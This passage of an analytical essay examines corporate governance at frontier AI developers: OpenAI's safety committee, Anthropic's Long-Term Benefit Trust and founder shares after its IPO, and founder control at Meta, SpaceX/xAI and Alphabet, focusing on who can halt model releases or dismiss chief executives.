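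### How other developers compare

Few developers specify who can stop the release of a model, judging by their published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They based their 65 weighted criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage and supported the scores with quotations and reasons.

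Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Only three developers had a board committee that oversees risk. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

OpenAI's board committee is far better documented than that of Anthropic, the other company that puts most emphasis on its unusual governance. But Anthropic scored 75% on having a senior executive dedicated to managing risk. Only three other companies' frameworks mentioned even a similar role, and OpenAI's was not one of them. An officer inside the company can work on safety full-time and would be more likely to hear about a June alert that same month. But a chief executive, who cannot dismiss Kolter, can usually dismiss such an officer.

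The 90% is a score for a written commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, without judging their quality, and that companies may not follow them. A committee that had halted five launches could therefore get the same score as one that had never questioned one.

California law adds some pressure to follow the documents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard for Altman to violate OpenAI's release procedure by ignoring the advisory group, since the procedure allows him to ignore it. The fine is also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

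### Testing the stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026. They think a company asked who inside it can stop a system should be able to give four things: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation. If the company has neither used nor tested a stop, they accept an honest admission of that and prefer it to a description of the company's procedures.

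OpenAI does fairly well on the first two. Altman is responsible for release decisions unless he delegates them, although the company does not routinely publish who made a particular one. The framework dates from April 2025 and the agreement with California from October of that year. OpenAI has much less to show on the other two. It hasn't published how many launches the committee has reviewed, questioned or changed, and there is no public record of a rehearsal. The 2025 framework gave "safety drills" a lower priority, on the grounds that continuous testing of safeguards was more durable. Such testing can show whether a filter works, but it doesn't show whether five directors would halt an imminent launch.

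This test can miss a veto that works without being used. If Altman expects Kolter's committee to reject a risky model, he may withdraw it or add safeguards before the committee has to act, and GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say that a count of stops is not a score, and that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. OpenAI could publish that number without revealing anything about its models. Until it does, outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that deters bad launches from one that never objects.

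If the committee did halt a model's release, the decision would probably be easier to maintain than the dismissal of November 2023. The chief executive would stay, so the directors would not need to find a successor and Microsoft would have no reason to offer the staff jobs. Most employees could also accept a delay of a few weeks. A long halt would be harder to maintain, especially if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, because employees and investors would worry about the value of their shares. The directors would then have to explain their decision better than the 2023 board did.

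A rehearsal could show some of this in advance. The committee could pick a real but minor launch, order a 48-hour halt without warning management, and have METR or another outside group track how long the order took to reach the engineers and who tried to get it reversed. The halt would annoy the product teams, but finding out whether the committee can stop a release is worth a two-day delay.

### Why a chief executive might be the right person to decide

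Someone has to weigh a model's dangers against its benefits, and there are good reasons for it to be the chief executive. One is that a single decision-maker is clearly responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named decision owner because responsibility is easily lost in a committee. Under the present rules, Altman would struggle to blame anyone else for a disaster, but if a launch also needed approval from the advisory group and the directors, each could blame the others.

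He also knows more about the company than outside directors can. OpenAI released at least three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, while Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora. If every launch needed their consent, they might delay harmless releases or start approving all of them out of habit.

Delaying a release may also leave people less safe, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them as well as help attackers exploit them. The advisory group's task is to assess severe risks, so it has little reason to consider what the public loses by waiting. If it had a veto, it could block a launch by never reaching a conclusion. The rule against filibusters prevents this.

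These are good reasons for letting Altman make most release decisions, but less convincing ones for letting him overrule his safety advisers without anyone else's consent. He chooses those advisers and can decline to reappoint them after a year. He also runs a company with widening losses and a stock-market listing ahead. Much of the risk from a dangerous model would fall on people with no say in the decision.

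A small change to the rules would keep most of the advantages. Altman could release a model alone if the advisory group recommended it, but would need the committee's consent to release one against the group's advice. The directors would then have to study only the disputed cases, and if they did nothing, the model would not be released. They would also need a say in who sits on the advisory group, because otherwise Altman could avoid disputes by appointing people who agree with him.

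## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold half the votes

Anthropic divides power over its chief executive, Dario Amodei, between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Amodei and his six co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, which gives them control over the election of the other three directors and most other shareholder votes. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes, but the founders may be able to overrule the trust if enough employees side with them.

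### The design of 2023

The founders left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 and wrote an early version of the trust into Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. The trust was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers used the time to look for flaws. Anthropic published an outline of the result in 2023.

The case for the trust starts with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who took no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its products affect them, but the public cannot. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology. As a public benefit corporation, it could take the public's interests into account, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic therefore made the trust a shareholder whose job was to look after the public's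 interests.

This shareholder is a "purpose trust", which under Delaware law serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It was to have five trustees. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it created Class T shares, which only the trust could hold. These shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number would grow over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Investors in that round and later ones got a board seat of their own. Anthropic wanted the trust's power to grow gradually so that it could correct mistakes, and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

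Anthropic also had to notify the trustees before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company. The trustees were to concentrate on rare decisions with very high stakes, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

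The board chose the first trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruist charity
- Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board

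Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps investors out of the selection, but a majority of trustees could decline to re-elect a dissenter, much as the directors of Debra Turner's foundation did. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called giving five people so much responsibility "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

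Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed for changes to it. It expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other shareholders. But it included "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board, but Anthropic's outline gave no figures.

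### The charge that the trust was powerless

AI Lab Watch criticized the failsafe in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily because Anthropic had not published the details. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

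Fried and Reiter, the legal scholars who think both companies' structures may be unmanageable, still consider Anthropic's better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust (Fortune, 2026). Whether that provision is a flaw depends on whom one expects to misuse their power. Fried and Reiter worry that unaccountable trustees will sacrifice too much of investors' money, whereas AI Lab Watch worried that investors would abolish the trust as soon as it cost them money.

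The criticism of the trust's secrecy was fair, but calling it "powerless" went too far. Shareholders have to organise a supermajority before they can use a failsafe, and the trustees' appointments stand until they do. The trust can therefore change who runs the company before shareholders overrule it. Its power would be weakest in a long dispute over money, when investors would have the time and motive to organise.

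As Anthropic prepared to list its shares, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, examined the certificate of incorporation that the company had amended that September. The certificate contained no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret on 7 October, as was a voting agreement that might have limited the trust's choice of directors. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, more than three years after it had announced the trust.

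### Three votes to three

Before the listing, Anthropic's board also had seven seats. Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that outside investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could fill the other four seats and had filled three, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

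The trust gained its promised majority with Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in an online review of its influence. That was more than a year early. But the majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. By 7 October the trustees had not replaced him.

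The empty seat mattered because the chief executive could break ties under the certificate. Suppose the six remaining directors had voted that summer on whether to delay a model, with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in favour and the Amodeis and Razavi against. The vote would have been tied 3 to 3, and Dario Amodei would have broken the tie in favour of release. If the trustees had filled the fourth seat with someone who wanted a delay, the delay would have passed 4 to 3.

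Amodei could not have used the tie-break where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would have in a vote on his own dismissal. A tie would still have kept him in office, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, and three out of six is not a majority. The motion would also have failed if he had stayed and abstained, but if he had left the room, three votes out of five would have been enough to dismiss him.

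There is no sign that the board split this way, and the trustees may have been slow to find a good candidate. Still, filling board seats is the trust's main job. The vacancy left the directors it elects without a majority for at least four months, in the year the company was preparing for the largest share listing in history.

### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Reuters had reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of common stock.

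| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the other three directors | No |
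| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders had no extra votes before the listing. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give them extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the structure with that of the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the directors.

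The single Class F share is harder to dilute than founder shares with ten votes each, because it has no fixed number of votes. It always carries 50.1% of the total, so its votes are

0.501 / 0.499 ≈ 1.004

times those of all the Class A shares. If there are 1 billion Class A shares, Class F has about 1.004 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 500 million Class A shares, Class F goes up to about 1.506 billion. Any Class A shares that the founders own add to their majority.

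No founder controls this vote alone. The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the continuing founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. With seven founders, the Amodeis need at least two of the others for a majority. If no four founders agree, outside investors generally decide the question.

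Documents filed with the prospectus show that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Under that rule, these votes hardly matter while the founders agree, but they could if the founders split.

The listing also ended the right of investors with preferred shares to elect one director by themselves. A general vote now fills the three seats outside the trust's four, so the founders can choose all three directors even if every outside shareholder votes against them.

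Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, it has used its exemption from the rules on independent directors to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is the chief executive's sister and closest colleague, and she also chairs the board that supervises him.

### Who can overrule the trust now

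*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In the 2023 design, a supermajority of shareholders held that power. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the power has moved from investors towards people who work at Anthropic.

This makes the trust safer from the threat AI Lab Watch described, because outside shareholders who wanted higher profits could no longer remove the trust unless the founders agreed. However, the trust is now more exposed to the people it is supposed to supervise. Employees report to the founders, and many own shares, which gives them the same interest in growth that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identified at OpenAI.

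The employees' role protects the trust from the founders acting alone. Founders who wanted to remove troublesome trustees would have to explain why to thousands of people, some of whom took the job because of Anthropic's safety commitments, and they could hardly keep such a campaign secret. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, so a quick override during a crisis seems unlikely. The strength of this protection depends on how large a majority of employees must agree. A popular chief executive could easily win a narrow majority, but would find it difficult to win two-thirds or more if even a minority of staff trusted the trustees.

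Outside shareholders can do very little if the trustees neglect their duties. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, which exclude the trust's shares and Class F, for a year and keep them throughout the case (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of all the shares would cost $150 billion, or somewhat less if nonvoting shares are excluded. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing could qualify before November 2027. By comparison, a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit and purpose.

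The trustees, Anthropic and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement. All of them are insiders or people whom insiders originally chose. OpenAI's critics could appeal to two attorneys general because a charity controlled the business. Anthropic was never a charity, and no state official negotiated terms with it before its listing.

The founders' votes are temporary. After most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has ended, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Class A shareholders would then presumably fill the seats that the trust does not control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, since it would still elect a majority of the board and no founders would be left to counterbalance it.

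Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. The staggered terms would slow a takeover. With seven directors in groups of two or three, a bidder who won every contested seat would need two annual elections to get a majority of four.

### An attempt to dismiss Dario Amodei

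Suppose the trust's directors conclude that Amodei has misled them about a model's safety tests. If all four of their seats are filled, they can ordinarily dismiss him as chief executive by 4 votes to 3, but they would have to be unanimous or win over one of the other three directors. Unlike OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, who could not act without Sutskever, they would not need an insider's vote.

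Sharma notes that the charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the four seats. The trust needs all four votes if the other directors oppose it, so the deciding vote may belong to someone the trustees could not choose entirely freely.

The trustees could start a dismissal themselves and replace any of their directors who refused to vote for it. They could also reverse a dismissal they disagreed with by replacing the directors responsible. The four directors would therefore be foolish to act without asking the trustees first.

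The trust can take away Amodei's job, but he would stay on the board because the general vote decides who holds his seat. Removing him from the board would take the votes of four of the seven founders, or a split among the founders combined with a majority of the Class A votes.

The founders could not simply fire the directors who had dismissed him, because only the trust, not Class F, can remove its four directors without cause. This is the biggest difference between Anthropic and a company whose founder has a majority of all the votes. Replacing the third director would not help the founders either, since they would still have only three votes out of seven. Founder LLC could sue the trustees for breaking the trust agreement, but a lawsuit would take months, during which a new chief executive would be running the company.

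The founders' best chance would be to persuade the employees to join them in overruling the trust. The founders could also threaten to resign. All seven have already left one AI developer to found another, and investors would surely back them if they did it again. But if most of them left, they would probably lose the Class F share and hand control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars to the trust. The threat is therefore less credible than it would be if they had no votes to lose.

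OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, so they threatened to leave. At Anthropic, employees could help reverse the decision while staying in their jobs. This might make the dispute calmer, because staff who only wanted to save the company would not have to threaten a mass resignation that could destroy it. Those who agreed with the directors could also vote against an override. But the Class E votes do not stop anyone from accepting a job elsewhere, and competitors would start recruiting immediately.

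The directors would also need to find a new chief executive. The obvious internal candidates are Daniela Amodei and the other co-founders, who might all refuse. An outsider would have to win over the researchers quickly while the share price fell.

A dismissal at Anthropic would have a better chance of lasting than Altman's dismissal at OpenAI did. A trust would support the directors, and their opponents would have to win a formal vote instead of only making the company ungovernable. This structure would help the directors most if employees were divided. If nearly all the staff supported Amodei, the directors would face the same informal pressure as OpenAI's board did, and the founders would also have a legal way to win.

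### Who decides whether to release a model

According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, but Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both are partly right, because the trustees usually have to act through the directors they choose, but Anthropic's safety policy gives them a direct veto in one situation.

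Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Staff also write Risk Reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or release are acceptable.

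The veto applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems already create the same danger, so its own model would add relatively little to it. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument.

This is a sensible place for Anthropic to require approval, because a company in a race is tempted to argue that "someone else will do it anyway," and every competitor can use that argument at the same time. The argument may also be correct, which is a good reason to have people without a financial stake check it. If either the board or the trust does nothing, the plan lacks the required approval. OpenAI, by contrast, releases a model unless the Safety and Security Committee intervenes.

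In all other cases, Amodei has at least as much control over releases as Altman. OpenAI has agreed with California that its committee can halt a launch, whereas Frazier said he had seen no "explicit mandate" in Anthropic's filing for management to defer to the board. The veto is also part of a policy that Anthropic can revise, and has revised. If management is the one who judges whether a report relies "heavily" on what competitors are doing, it can avoid the veto by giving other reasons. Sharma asks who makes sure that the approvals come before the release, and how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

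Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee to help oversee models. In late October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan, both appointed by the trust. Neither is an AI researcher, unlike Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's committee. But Narasimhan has useful experience for this work, because he runs a company that cannot sell a drug until regulators accept evidence of its safety.

Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask their finance chief to calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably afford one. Mowshowitz puts its pre-listing cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a delay cost 25% of that quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose $4.2 billion, or about 3% of its cash.

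A longer slowdown would be much harder. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If caution made Anthropic miss those targets, Google, which is also a competitor, could withhold the money, and the directors' votes would not protect the company from that.

### Whether the trustees have ever said no

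The trust does not appear to have opposed Anthropic's management in public. Its visible actions have been appointing directors and new trustees. In October 2026 it added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as a trustee (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees also have a regular opportunity to criticise the company in their commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

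The trustees' public silence is weak evidence about their influence. Because they can replace four directors, they may be able to get what they want in private, and a public quarrel in the months before the listing would have hurt everyone involved. But the silence is just as consistent with trustees who rarely disagree with Amodei, or who don't press the point when they do. It would be easier to tell if the trustees published how many Risk Reports they have had to approve and whether they sent any back.

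### Protection from investors, and from whom else

Anthropic defends the founders' votes on the grounds that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There is a reasonable case for this. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Without the founders' votes, if Amodei delayed a model for safety reasons and the share price fell, an unhappy fund could campaign for three board seats. The fund could not win a majority, but its directors would see confidential information and could make every later delay harder.

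The trust already protected a majority of the board from such a campaign. Class F adds control over the remaining seats and over general shareholder proposals. Class F therefore mainly protects the founders, and it helps the mission only while they remain committed to it. At the listing, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. He may well be right, but a structure meant to last for decades has to allow for founders who change their minds or misjudge a danger while trying to avoid it.

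Critics also doubt that the legal documents commit Anthropic to much. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room" on its promise to humanity. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so it was a good place to tell them plainly that Anthropic might give up revenue for safety. Shareholders who had read that warning would find it harder to object later.

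Mowshowitz also says the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". Christiano, who has since left, was the only technical AI safety researcher among the founding trustees. The three directors the trust had in place before the listing made their careers in entertainment, medicine, business and government. Still, experienced directors like these would probably have been more useful to OpenAI's board in November 2023 than another machine learning expert.

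But the trustees now have to approve some Risk Reports, and to do that well they must judge whether a new model adds little to the danger from competitors' systems. They can hire advisers, but they would still need to know enough to disagree with Anthropic's own experts. This is the easiest complaint about the trust to address, because the trustees elect their own successors and could add an AI safety researcher at their next vote without approval from Amodei, the other founders or any shareholder.

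## Meta, SpaceX and Google: leaders whom outside shareholders cannot outvote

Anthropic's founders hold half the general vote but cannot choose most of the directors. Mark Zuckerberg can choose every director at Meta, and so can Elon Musk at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. Google's founders have similar control over its parent company, Alphabet, where Demis Hassabis runs the Google DeepMind laboratory.

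### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he held 341.8 million Class B shares on 1 April 2026. That is about 13.5% of Meta's shares, but each carries ten votes, which gives him 60.8% of the votes.

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent, but all twelve serve one-year terms. If any voted to dismiss Zuckerberg, he could replace them at the next annual meeting, if not sooner.

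Investors regularly propose that Meta move to one vote per share. In 2026 NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan made the proposal and suggested phasing out the extra votes over seven years. It failed on 27 May by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Meta does not publish separate voting results for each class of shares. *Meta AGM Results*, from a corporate-governance newsletter, estimates how other shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, assuming he followed the board's recommendations.

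| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
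| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

The 85.2% estimate is consistent with the proponents' own figures of 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and 88% in 2025. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) had urged investors to support a proposal to publish results by share class, which would have removed the need to estimate. That proposal also failed, although most outside votes favoured it. Elkann, one of two directors who attended less than 75% of their meetings in 2025, kept his seat despite losing the outside vote.

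Outside shareholders cast nearly four-fifths of their votes for Zuckerberg, so they were not trying to get rid of him. They apparently wanted the power to remove him in case they needed it later. They also rejected all three of the table's proposals on AI and child safety. Some may have thought Meta's existing reports were good enough, but the votes give little reason to expect that Meta would be more cautious about AI if all its shares had equal votes.

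### Seven years to reach a trial

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue. In the largest such suit at Meta, they sought at least $7 billion on the company's behalf (Insurance Journal, 2025). An outside developer had collected data from millions of Facebook users without their consent, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used it while working for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, fined the company $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. The shareholders alleged that the directors had failed to stop the violations and had then overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from paying anything himself.

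Karen Sbriglio filed the first complaint in April 2018 (PPC Land). The trial began on 16 July 2025 and was the first in Delaware on an oversight claim (Bloomberg Law, *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval*, 2026). One witness testified that the directors had considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was personally involved in the privacy failures (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*). The two sides settled after a day of testimony, so Zuckerberg did not testify.

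The shareholders settled for $190 million, less than 3% of what they had sought. Insurers paid it, and the money went to Meta. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to monitor privacy more closely, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code on directors' conflicts of interest. The court approved the deal in April 2026.

David Scott, whose firm represented the shareholders, said in Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* that the case had sent "a clear message" to powerful directors. The case probably did make some directors more careful, because the defendants came within days of cross-examination. But it took seven years, the directors paid nothing themselves, and no one lost a seat because of it.

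The FTC's 2019 order limited Zuckerberg's power more directly, in ways that outside shareholders could not have imposed by voting. It required a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy and gave the committee's members some protection from removal. Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certification.

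A controlling founder can also seek to reincorporate the company in a state with more favorable law. Several companies, including Musk's carmaker Tesla, left Delaware after its judges ruled against insiders, and the state overhauled its corporate law in 2025 to stop others from following. Meta has said it is considering a move, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve one.

### The clause that keeps Musk in office

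SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, and since taking over xAI it has also developed the Grok models. It listed its shares in June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company expected Musk to have about 83.5% of the votes after a sale of that size (SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026)). Before the listing, he held 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026).

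Musk's legal position is stronger than Zuckerberg's. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a charter under which only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and he holds 91.6% of the Class B shares. Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April that no one could fire Musk without his consent. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal clause "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive (Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*).

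Suppose a board learns that its chief executive has lied about a model's safety tests. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, appoint a successor and publish their reasons. He would probably return as chief executive within weeks, but he would have to overrule them openly. SpaceX's directors could ask Musk to leave, or they could resign and explain why.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Class B shares generally turn into ordinary Class A shares when their owner sells them, so the class would shrink as Musk sold. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than that number to outvote them, out of about 13.16 billion shares in the whole company:

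477 million / 13,160 million ≈ 3.6%

Even if Musk held less than 4% of SpaceX's shares, he could still choose most of its directors and block his own dismissal. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn about this in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*. A leader who has sold most of his shares has much less reason to care what happens to other shareholders.

In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that the extra votes have no end date (CII, 2026). It wants such votes to expire seven years after a listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them.

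### Suing under Texas law

SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Texas law and the company's own bylaws make it much harder to challenge the directors than it would be in Delaware:

- Shareholders must hold 3% of the company's shares to bring a derivative suit. At the listing price, that was about $53 billion worth. Delaware sets no minimum for an ordinary derivative suit.
- Those who qualify must prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.
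- Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions. Most disputes go to the Texas Business Court, with private arbitration as a fallback.
- To put a proposal to a vote, shareholders must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

Outside shareholders at SpaceX have less than 17% of the votes, so anyone who wanted to propose equal voting rights there, as investors do at Meta, would have to solicit Musk himself. Sbriglio could sue Meta's directors as an individual shareholder, but at SpaceX she would have needed to assemble a group holding tens of billions of dollars in shares.

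Among SpaceX's directors and officers, only Musk and Antonio Gracias are associated with stakes above 3%. Funds connected to Gracias own about 3.8%. His investment firm also leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. The terms may well be fair, but a shareholder who suspected otherwise would find it very hard to get a court to review them.

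Courts may strike down some of these rules. Federal law reserves certain securities cases for federal courts, and SpaceX acknowledges that its attempt to send them to a Texas court is untested. But a federal judge has upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company.

### xAI loses its public purpose and its founders

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

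The public lost little from the change, because it could not have enforced xAI's purpose anyway. The change mattered more to anyone inside the company who wanted to delay a model, because they could no longer argue that xAI had a legal duty to weigh the public's interests. SpaceX, xAI's parent company since the takeover, is an ordinary for-profit corporation.

All eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Not all of their reasons are known. Fortune (2026) reported that Igor Babuschkin left to start a venture-capital firm and Greg Yang left because of his health. Jimmy Ba, who resigned in February, had reportedly been under pressure to improve the models' performance. He had overseen safety as well as research, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*.

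Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers also left after SpaceX took over. Some resigned and others lost their jobs, so the total doesn't show how many left in protest.

The departures stalled xAI's biggest AI project, according to Fortune (2026). Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). SpaceX has since rented spare computing capacity to Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors.

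Musk's own position did not change, and investors bought $85.7 billion of SpaceX shares less than three months after the last co-founder left. Even a coordinated walkout could hardly have removed him. Staff pressure worked at OpenAI because the directors could reverse their own decision, whereas no SpaceX director can dismiss Musk. Researchers could at most make Grok worse by leaving, and hope that he would offer concessions to keep them.

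### Hassabis and the independence DeepMind never got

Hassabis has none of these protections. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, who can dismiss him. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace the board because they hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

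Hassabis is therefore easier to dismiss than the chief executives of most other frontier developers. But none of his superiors has a special duty to put safety first, and they could remove him as easily for being too cautious as for being reckless.

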